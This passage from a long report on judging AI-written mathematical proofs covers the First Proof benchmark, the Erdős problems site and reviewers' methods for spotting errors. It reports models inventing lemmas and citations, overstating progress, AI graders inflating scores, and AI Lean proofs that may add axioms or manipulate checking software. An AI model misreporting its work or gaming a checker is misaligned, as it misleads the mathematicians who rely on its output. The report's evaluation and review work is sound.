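Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. Momus's builders reported signs of a technical fault that had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so its single pass may understate its ability.

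ProofCouncil has verdicts on only nine of the ten problems because repeated errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering Problem 6. Its score has therefore been reported in different ways, all based on the same referee reports. Counting all ten problems, it beat ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by six to five. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its builders' paper, leaves out Problem 6, which ChatGPT had solved, and gives six of nine against four of nine. The organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved Problem 6 too, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best model with "six or seven" of the ten.

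Problem 3 shows why grading needed experts. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

The inequality fails for p = 0.4. With three coins of weight 1/3, at least two must land heads, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. Similar examples rule out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Below 1/3 the inequality may always hold, but nobody has proved it. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture that has been only partly resolved in almost forty years.

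ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality when p is 1/k for any whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6, which the referees thought was new. They passed it with minor revisions. ChatGPT claimed the whole range up to 1/3, but its argument depended on two lemmas that are not in the papers it cited for them. A slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply another open conjecture. The UCLA system relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them. A program that only compared final answers with what mathematicians suspect is true would have ranked ChatGPT's answer above ProofCouncil's.

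Language models are cheaper graders than human experts, but some give scores that are too high. *QEDBench* (2026) compared the two on university-level proofs and found that several AI graders gave higher scores on average than the experts did. Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores the most, by up to 0.36 on a scale where human graders gave the best system's proofs an average of 0.91. Those graders are no longer the strongest models, but a benchmark that uses a newer one has to run the same comparison before anyone can trust its scores.

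ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 would have been especially likely to fool a careless grader. It deduced the result in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The supposed theorem was essentially the problem itself and does not appear in Guth's paper, which all three referees noticed.

The grading rule also let proofs pass despite poor attribution. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently answered. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, in places line by line, and two of them reused his labels without citing his paper. The editors wrote that journals would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately if a person had submitted it. But they had told referees to give any correct, comprehensible proof minor revisions or better, however bad its citations, so all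 three passed. This rule seems right for measuring whether a system can prove things, but a reader who sees only the total would not know that a pass could include what the organizers called plagiarism in a human author.

According to the editors' summaries, referees mostly disagreed about how serious a fault was. On ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions and the other called it essentially flawless. The referees of its answer to Problem 8 had a longer debate. That answer presented a crucial step as a known fact, but one of the two papers it cited for the step proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and had ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to recommend rejection or major revisions, and the editors chose rejection. Neither dispute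 affected whether the answer passed.

The organizers also set aside a few more problems, separate from the graded benchmark, for anyone to try informally, as in February. The first two were due for release on 17 June, with solutions a week later. The organizers asked participants to post complete transcripts and a record of the computing they had used, and to discuss the results on a public chat server. They did not plan to verify anyone's claims.

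### Taking marks off for wrong answers

The June systems lost nothing by submitting a bad proof instead of leaving a problem blank, but referees had to read it. For the third batch, in October, the organizers introduced negative scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark and zero for a blank. If a correct proof earned 1 and a hopeless one −1, a system with probability q of being right would have an expected score of q − (1 − q) for answering. This is positive only when q is above one half, so a system that can estimate its own reliability should leave a problem blank when q is below that.

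First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now using OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra along with other models, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, and a harness called MerLean solved four. Humanize, built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, solved none.

Only Siege, Anthropic's entry, left many problems blank. It answered five of the ten, three of them correctly. Its success rate on the problems it answered was 60 percent, against 70 percent for Astra, which answered all ten. Five answers are too few to judge how well Siege can tell its good proofs from its bad ones, but two were wrong, so the referees could not assume that an answer was correct because Siege had submitted it.

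First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a pass for a correct proof no longer hid its other faults. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil had seven with adequate citations, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition.

According to First Proof's announcement, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems in October than in June. ProofCouncil solved nine in October, so the claim is correct only if its June total is seven, which counts a problem it never answered as solved. The OpenAI model did go from five to seven, but the October problems were different, and their known proofs could run to 12 pages instead of eight. If each set of ten is treated as a random sample of such problems, a difference of two could be due to chance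 alone. The fall in price is clearer. The single OpenAI model cost $117 to run in June and $36 in October, while ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888.

Once the answers are public, anyone can run another system on the same problems, but the result is weaker evidence. The developers of a harness called Ansatz did this with the third batch. They hid the authors' statements from Ansatz, worked offline, and had a second language model compare its results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* says that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

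### When nobody knows the answer

Tests with secret answers can only use problems that someone has already solved, so they can't test whether a model can solve a problem that nobody has. Testing that requires open problems. Organizers then don't have to worry about leaked answers, but they have no solution to grade against and no way to know which problems a perfect system could solve. They must also check that a supposedly open problem hasn't already been settled in an obscure paper.

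In September 2026 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The budget is fixed at $300 or 72 hours per problem. Solutions found within the budget are counted separately from the rest, because someone who spends ten times as much on a favourite problem may well solve it without showing much about how the system would do on the next one.

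*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports the number of problems attempted as well as the number solved. The group's best agent, which wrote proofs in Lean, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. Announcing only the nine solutions would make the agent seem more capable than its 2.5 percent success rate suggests. Including the failures also raises the cost per solution. If every attempt cost $300, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved.

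The number of attempts matters for correctness too. Suppose a system tries 353 problems and produces 9 correct proofs and 344 wrong ones, and human checkers catch 98 percent of the wrong ones. They will accept about seven wrong proofs, and a reader who sees the 16 accepted proofs cannot tell that nearly half are wrong. If seven of the ten proofs in a challenge were correct, the same checkers would accept a wrong one in only about one such challenge in 17. Lean would catch nearly all of the invalid arguments, but it would not detect that someone had given it the wrong statement to prove.

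OpenAI's October release of 372 results should also be judged against the number of problems the model tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts that number at about 4,000. That is a success rate of about 9 percent. OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the problems tried. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45 percent.

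A budget and a list of attempts still leave out much about how a result was produced. In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues, many of whom worked on the UCLA harness, want evaluations to take account of the exact statement, the configuration of the model and its tools, the resources used, any human interventions and the history of review. OpenAI's account of its February attempts gave some of this information in general terms, but not the number of times the model had tried each question.

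### Prizes for solutions and for mistakes

A cash prize for solving a famous problem encourages people to submit anything that might be right. In 1908 the Göttingen academy of sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The academy received 621 attempts in the first year. Under the rules, a proof had to be published, and the academy had to wait at least two years after publication before awarding the prize so that other mathematicians could examine the proof. Andrew Wiles collected the money in 1997.

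The Clay Mathematics Institute has similar rules for its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The institute does not accept solutions directly, so people gain nothing by emailing it AI-generated proofs. Its scientific advisers will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. These conditions leave most of the checking to journals and other mathematicians.

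Acceptance is a separate condition because publication in a journal may not persuade a proof's critics, as happened with Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, which is not a Millennium problem. By contrast, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, but other mathematicians worked through it in detail and agreed that it was right. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he declined it.

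Under the two-year rule, a solution published in 2026 can't qualify for the prize before 2028. The rule applies to the year's AI-assisted claims about Millennium problems. A formal proof might persuade mathematicians sooner, but it would not shorten the wait.

For most of the problems, the rules also have the advisers consider whether a counterexample really resolves the intended question. If the problem is still open after rewording it or excluding a special case, they may recommend a small prize instead of the million. Someone who found a loophole like the scaled fifth powers would therefore not collect the full amount.

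Rewards for finding mistakes are less common. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades sent $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. In 2023 the Japanese entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars to the first mathematician to publish a paper showing an inherent flaw in Mochizuki's theory. A misprint in a textbook is easy to confirm, but mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is flawed. Scholze and Stix had described what they considered a fatal flaw in the abc proof five years before Kawakami's offer, but Mochizuki's supporters did not agree that it was one, and a larger prize could not resolve that disagreement.

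First Proof gives every referee modest research funding for checking, whether or not they find a mistake. Part of the money comes from unrestricted donations by the AI companies whose systems First Proof tests.

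## The Erdős problems website as a public checking ground

Volunteers check the claims on erdosproblems.com, whereas First Proof pays its referees. The site lists problems from Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. He posed thousands in papers and letters, and often promised money to whoever solved one first. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, so in early 2023 he started a list for himself. ChatGPT wrote the code for the site. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom put the list online so that he could reach it from anywhere, and thought that perhaps nobody else would use it.

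### How a problem's status changes

Each problem has its own page listing its number, statement, source, and status, with remarks on what people have proved. Erdős's wording was often hard to follow, so Bloom has rewritten many of the questions. In the site's FAQ, he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed a question's meaning.

"Open" on the site means that Bloom does not know of a published solution. He tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is unsolved, and to search the literature before putting much work into it. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician who has contributed a good deal to the site, worked on problem #490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He later found the solution in an old paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős." Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI tell this story in a chapter of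 *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), where they write that in practice "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

In August 2025 Bloom added a comment thread to each problem. Anyone can post a proof or a reference there, and other users look for mistakes or earlier sources. Bloom updates the page if he accepts the claim. No editor assigns referees, so how much checking a claim gets depends on who is interested.

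Problem #1102 shows the process working well. It concerns sets of whole numbers that have no repeated prime factor. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and once nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument on the site in November 2025. Later that day Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw. The two discussed it until Tao agreed that the argument worked. Van Doorn could defend his proof because he had thought of it himself and understood it.

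The Combinatorics Foundation now pays Erdős's prizes, and it waits until a reputable journal has published the solution. A change in a problem's status on the website therefore doesn't earn anyone money.

### The ten problems of October 2025

On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search." He explained that it had "solved" problem #339 by finding that somebody else had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports that Sellke next announced that the model had done the same for ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had all been open for decades.

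Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." He wrote that GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems and that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post came down and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. The phrase "found solutions" could have meant finding them in existing literature, but the description of the problems as "previously unsolved" was false.

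Sawhney and Sellke published a fuller inventory in November. GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more, where the posts had claimed eleven. It had also caught a misprint in #1041. Its one new contribution was an idea for #848. Sawhney and Sellke settled that problem by combining the idea with suggestions that van Doorn and two other commenters had already made on the site.

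The searches were difficult enough to justify some of the excitement. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed #339 in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and any of those might have contained the answer. The answer to #1043 was a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. A 1984 paper had settled #515 by proving a more general result in another field's terms, without mentioning Erdős or his question. Sawhney and Sellke had told the model to look for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. They saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

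Bloom agreed that the model's literature searching was impressive and said there was no need to describe it as something else. He and Tao began posting their own unsuccessful searches on the site. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. The evidence is weak because a search can miss a solution written in unfamiliar vocabulary, but the post saves the next person from repeating the search.

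### Old proofs that look new

The ten solutions came with references, so anyone could see that they were old. A model can also reproduce a published proof without citing it, and then even specialists may believe the proof is new.

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe such a case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They asked the model about a coding theory problem that had interested them for years. It first gave several wrong arguments, one of them based on an invented answer on a question-and-answer site. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof of half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the full result nearly three years before, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. In a fresh session, GPT-5 Pro cited Alon's paper when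 asked what it knew about the question.

Two hobbyists made a similar mistake on the Erdős site. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, had met on a chat server about AI. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem sound easier than it was. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for #333 and said it was, to the best of their knowledge, the first previously unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

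A DeepMind team already knew about the 1977 paper. From 2 to 9 December it had run Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many answers survived each stage of checking:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
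| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Fifty of Aletheia's answers were correct but had no value because they addressed questions Erdős had not meant to ask. Usually Aletheia had misread a technical term that has several legitimate meanings, though sometimes the site or Erdős had left something out of the problem statement. The team's experts judged that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

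The slowest part of the team's work was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the right problem, not checking the proofs. The count of new solutions was once nine. Quanta Magazine gives it as four, which suggests that yet another one has turned up in an old paper. Feng and colleagues concede that their own figures are at best an upper bound on the number of new solutions.

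They also explain why this keeps happening. Human mathematicians rarely publish a result and then learn that it is old, but these solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. A 1981 paper answered #1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors noticing that they had resolved an Erdős problem. Aletheia found the counterexample to #397 in December, and other users later found it with GPT-5.2 Pro. It turned out to solve a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A formal proof would not have revealed the earlier work, since Lean can accept an old argument as readily as a new one.

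### Sorting and counting the claims

After October, announcements of "solved" problems could mean anything from a new proof to a forgotten reference. Tao started a wiki page that separates them. *Reading the Erdős Testbed*, a set of slides from 2026, describes its present categories. *Reading the Erdős Testbed* lists three things that the page records about a contribution:

- **Primary role:** whether the AI worked alone, alongside existing literature, by building on that literature, or with people.
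- **Secondary role:** whether it helped with literature search, formalization, rewriting, computation or proof checking.
- **Status:** whether the outcome is a full solution, a candidate solution, a partial result, an incorrect proof or an argument with major gaps.

Under this scheme, the ten October solutions count as literature search. Scientific American reported that, by the wiki's count, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly through such searches.

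Tao has warned that people rarely publish failures, while successes spread quickly on social media. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven therefore built a public log of attempts. The Decoder reports that the log showed success rates of only 1 to 2 percent on Erdős problems, with most successes on the easier ones. Reviewers can label an entry "incorrect," "trivial" or what *Problem Hunting with LLMs* calls a "technicality," an answer that formally addresses the statement but misses the intended problem.

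DeepMind's figures are similar. Aletheia's 13 useful answers came from 700 attempts, just under 2 percent, and only five seemed new. The later DeepMind agent that solved nine of 353 did about as well, but its team attempted only problems already stated in formal logic. Later systems may do much better. Epoch AI (2026) reports that of the 68 problems in its Erdős set, all open in August 2026, 17 had solutions by late October, counting those that people found without AI.

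The table below shows how the site's totals changed. The first row comes from Sawhney and Sellke, the second from Feng and colleagues, and the third from Quanta Magazine. The last row comes from Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which charts the database that Bloom and Tao maintain.

| Date | Listed | Solved | Open or unresolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
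| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

The number of solved problems grew by 156 in a year, but the number of unsolved ones fell by only 40 because the list kept growing. The 156 includes problems solved by people and may include some that already had solutions when Bloom added them, so it is not a count of AI solutions. The last column also includes 52 problems with special labels. "Falsifiable," for example, means that a finite computation could show the statement false but could not prove it true.

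Willems counts 318 problems with a solution in Lean. Five of these were still listed as unresolved, because a Lean proof can enter the database before a person has reviewed it, and it is sensible to wait for that review. In February 2026, when First Proof was about to release its first answers, Tao recommended the Erdős site's guidance on raising confidence in AI-generated proofs to people outside the site. He emphasized formalization in Lean, which can give extremely high confidence if used correctly, but warned that a Lean certificate from an AI may be worthless if no Lean expert has supervised the work. The proof may add its own axioms, manipulate the checking software, or establish a subtly different statement.

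Many users ask another model, or a new session of the same one, to check a proof. Price does this repeatedly until the proof looks workable. This takes little effort and removes some bad proofs, but Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that models still miss many errors and report some that do not exist. Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers, and people found at least 137 of them fundamentally flawed.

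### Four solutions and who checked them

Van Doorn did most of the thinking on #367, which concerns repeated prime factors in runs of consecutive whole numbers. In November 2025 he posted a disproof of part of it that depended on an identity he believed but had not proved. dwohnitmok summarizes the next steps in *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, based on Tao's own account. Tao gave the identity to Gemini Deep Think, which proved it. Tao then rewrote the proof in more elementary terms. Boris Alexeev, another regular on the site, used Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, to formalize the argument in Lean. He wrote the formal statement himself so that the tool could not prove something easier. A person who understood the problem was present at each step, and nobody had to accept a model's output on trust.

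Barreto and Price had a more autonomous success with #728 in early January 2026, about ten days after their mistake over #333. The problem uses factorials, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Erdős and his co-authors asked, roughly, whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b each at least a fixed fraction of n, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n.

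Taken literally, the question is trivial. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so both products are n! × b! and one divides the other. This was clearly not the intended question, so the site's users worked out a version that keeps a and b well below n. GPT-5.2 Pro solved that version after some feedback on its first attempt, and Barreto had Aristotle certify the argument. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the site's most prolific commenter, then had ChatGPT turn the formal proof back into prose.

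Tao wrote that the AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and "in the spirit of the problem" as the community had reconstructed it. Nobody had found the same result in the literature, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, has since stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently that of the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The proof was valid and probably new, but users had to decide what the question was before they could judge how much that mattered.

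Specialists found Price's next major result, on Problem #1196, more surprising. The problem dates from 1966 and concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. The question was whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all numbers a in such a set, when every number is larger than x, can exceed 1 by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. In April 2026 ChatGPT gave Price a proof that it cannot.

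Earlier attempts at the problem began by translating it into probability theory. ChatGPT worked with the original formulation, and in Tao's view its proof implicitly connected whole numbers and probability in a new way. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, an expert on primitive sets, compared it to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of human taste and convention. Daniel Litt, who is generally unimpressed by AI's results so far, told Castelvecchi that it was "reasonably interesting," though he did not think the same of the earlier Erdős solutions.

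Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify such proofs. Barreto helped him find mathematicians who were able and willing to do so, and also had software from Math, Inc. formalize the solution automatically. In May the two published a paper with Tao, Lichtman and others. This answers the worry about authors who can't explain their own proofs, but only because the result was interesting enough for experts to spend time on it, and a less interesting proof from Price might have gone unread.

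OpenAI handled the unit-distance problem, #90 on Bloom's list, differently. The problem concerns u(n), the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the four corners of two equilateral triangles with unit sides and one side in common give five. A large square grid gives nearly 2n pairs, and Erdős knew arrangements that give somewhat more. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, states the question as whether, for every ε > 0, u(n) is less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that it is, and most mathematicians agreed.

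On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had used tools from algebraic number theory to find a counterexample. The model had to show that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for arbitrarily large n. A single arrangement would not refute the conjecture, which allows exceptions for small n. Checking the result therefore requires following an argument, unlike checking the Jacobian counterexample.

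This time OpenAI had outsiders examine the proof before the announcement. It released the result with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance and gave a streamlined version. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "a really impressive piece of work" and described the construction as intimidating. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture for real numbers.

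Their use of the ideas is good evidence that people understood the proof, and probably better than praise in a paper that OpenAI released. But the model was not public, so outsiders could not run it. The original paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. The nine mathematicians could vouch for the argument, but readers had to rely on the company's account of how the model had produced it.

### What happened to the volunteers

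For several months most of the new AI results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, which surprised Bloom, given how much attention the companies were paying to his site. He was less pleased that people who could not follow the mathematics were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages after having an AI generate the proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he told Quanta Magazine.

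Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer works on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he said, although he expects that many and perhaps most good mathematicians will use AI. Tao has stepped away from the community to get his own work done. Before that, he objected to van Doorn's proof of #1102, had the missing identity in #367 checked, and explained what the solution to #728 did and did not achieve. Even if more people submit proofs, the site may not attract anyone who can replace him as a checker.

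According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that relying on Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from proofs, because people cannot always read a proof that Lean accepts. That seems a fair criticism of a formal proof with no readable version, but it applies less to #1196 or the unit-distance problem, where mathematicians rewrote the arguments and learned from them.

Van Doorn is happy with the change, even though he says that AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is and deserve most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He studies a model's answer until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it. He thinks his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. He worked on problems alone in his room before he joined the site, but now people write to invite him to think about ideas with them.

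## How reviewers find errors in a machine-written proof

A referee reading someone else's forty-page proof has to decide where to look first, unlike Wouter van Doorn, who can spend as long as he likes on a model's answer because he picks the problems that interest him. Studies from 2025 and 2026 keep finding the same few kinds of mistake, so the referee can start by checking for those.

### Common errors

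The mathematicians who set First Proof's February questions also described how models had failed on them. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) lists error types drawn from these accounts. On a question in algebraic topology, for example, models attributed nonexistent lemmas to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and at least one run seems to have made up an entire paper. Answers to the June problems contained similar inventions. One answer to Problem 10 defined the problem's central concept incorrectly and cited a paper published before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality.

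A citation can also be real and still not support the step. ChatGPT's answer to June's Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, used a result that holds almost everywhere, meaning at all points except a set of probability zero, but treated it as holding everywhere. The answer called this property the "key point," and Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

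Machine-written proofs often rely on a result without citing a source that reviewers can check. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, had asked, in effect, whether a random field from quantum physics and a shifted copy of it have the same events of probability zero. They do not, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that they do. It started from the claim that the field has the same probability-zero events as a much simpler one. It called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory," but the claim is false in three dimensions. Everything the model deduced from the claim was validly derived.

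Some proofs are valid but answer an easier question than the one asked. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and excluded processes whose rules refer to that distribution. A model offered the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method whose rules do refer to it. The UCLA system's answer to June's Problem 4 proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) gives a textbook example of the error, a proof of "A if and only if B" that shows only that A implies B.

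The model's answer to Mohammed Abouzaid's own February question, about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces, had a fault that is harder to see. The model smoothed the surface correctly near every corner but never checked that the smoothed regions fitted together where they overlapped. Penrose's impossible staircase has the same defect, because each corner looks fine but the whole staircase can't be built.

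How common each error is depends on the model and the problems. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), flawed logic was the most common error judges found in models' answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and models often treated critical steps as trivial. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) found that unsupported inference was the most common error when models had no extra background material. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not confirm any invented citations in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than those First Proof tested, although invented citations are a well-known problem. They could not tell whether the model or their choice of three questions explained the difference.

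Incorrect machine-written solutions usually include no warning to the reader. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions examined in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), only 114 included an acknowledgement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of these came from OpenAI's o3.

### A short false proof

Each curve in a sequence lies above the interval from 0 to 1. At every point of the interval, the height of the curves shrinks to zero as the sequence goes on. The claim is that the area under the curves must shrink to zero too.

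1. Choose any small height h.
2. Above each point, the curves eventually drop below h and stay there, so there is a number N such that the height is below h from the Nth curve on.
3. From the Nth curve on, the whole curve therefore lies below h.
4. The interval has length 1, so the area under each of these curves is at most h.
5. Since h can be as small as anyone likes, the area shrinks to zero.

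The claim is false because curves can shrink to zero at every point while the area under them does not. For n of 2 or more, let the nth curve be a triangle whose base runs from 0 to 2/n and whose height is n. Its area is always ½ × 2/n × n = 1. The curve's height at 0 is always zero, and its height at any other point is zero once n is large enough that the point lies outside the base.

The error is in the move from step 2 to step 3. Step 2 gives each point its own N, while step 3 needs one N that works for all points. The point 1/10 is outside the base from the 20th triangle on, but the point 1/1,000 is outside only from the 2,000th on, and for any N, some points are still inside the base of the Nth triangle. Logicians call this mistake swapping quantifiers. It is like concluding from "every train has a driver" that one driver drives every train. The swap is easy to miss because the words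 "there is a number N" in step 2 leave open whether N depends on the point.

A model might replace steps 2 to 4 with a reference to the dominated convergence theorem. The theorem is real, but it gives the conclusion only when all the curves lie under one fixed curve with finite area, and the triangles do not. A reviewer who checked only that the theorem exists would pass the proof.

### Working through a suspect proof

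A sensible reviewer starts by comparing the statement proved with the one the claimant announced. This takes minutes and catches problems that checking the algebra would miss, as with the answer to Williams's question.

Reviewers can also quickly test small and extreme cases before reading the argument. The triangles came from asking what happens if nearly all the area sits next to one point. For June's Problem 4, which compares the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes, the Momus system's answer stated two inequalities on its first page. A referee multiplied every length by c and found that the left side of each inequality grew by a factor of c⁴ and the right side by a factor of c⁵, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size. Larry Guth's original inequalities pass this test because both sides of each grow at the same rate.

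For each citation that matters, the reviewer opens the source and checks that it contains the cited statement and that the statement's conditions hold in the proof. Software can do part of this. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's program extracted 22 references from their eight proofs and matched 16 to real papers, though its matching was too loose to catch the wrong initials for Ravenel in one reference. More importantly, a proof can have sound references and still fail. All eight proofs were wrong or incomplete, and in each one Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found at least one unsupported claim that the argument depended on.

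A second program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument," and a language model then judged whether each claim needed a proof. All five claims that the model flagged were real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no telltale phrase. Most of those four applied a genuine theorem or technique in a setting where it does not work, which a reviewer can detect only by knowing or looking up its conditions.

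The reviewer next looks for the lemma that the proof most depends on. Human proofs usually give the hardest step the most space, but Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that many machine-written proofs gave routine parts meticulous detail and treated the hard part hastily. The UCLA system's answer to Problem 9 included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 covered easy material at length, then gave the crucial step one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant books. Uneven detail doesn't prove that anything is wrong, and the UCLA answer passed, but a reviewer with limited time should spend it on the hard steps that get little space.

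Once the key lemma is isolated, the reviewer can try to refute it directly, as the June referees did when they found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas for Problem 3. The reviewer can also use Richard Lipton's 2010 test and check whether the same method would prove something false. Step 3 of the false proof would show that the highest point of the curves shrinks to zero. If the triangles keep their bases but are all one unit high, their areas are 1/n, so the conclusion is true for these curves. But their highest point is always 1, so the argument fails even where its conclusion is true.

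A lemma deserves the same suspicion if it would settle a well-known open problem and the author doesn't mention this. A few years ago, a reviewer could have rejected such a lemma almost automatically. After the results of 2026, the reviewer has to read it, but it is still far more likely to be wrong than right.

Finally, the reviewer puts the manuscript away and tries to prove the key lemma from its statement alone, because someone reading along tends to accept the author's route and fill small gaps without noticing. Language models do this too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that repeated a proof's invalid reasoning and approved it, and another case where it supplied a missing justification itself and then passed the proof as complete. One of the paper's instructions makes use of this habit by having the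 model repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

### How many errors people catch

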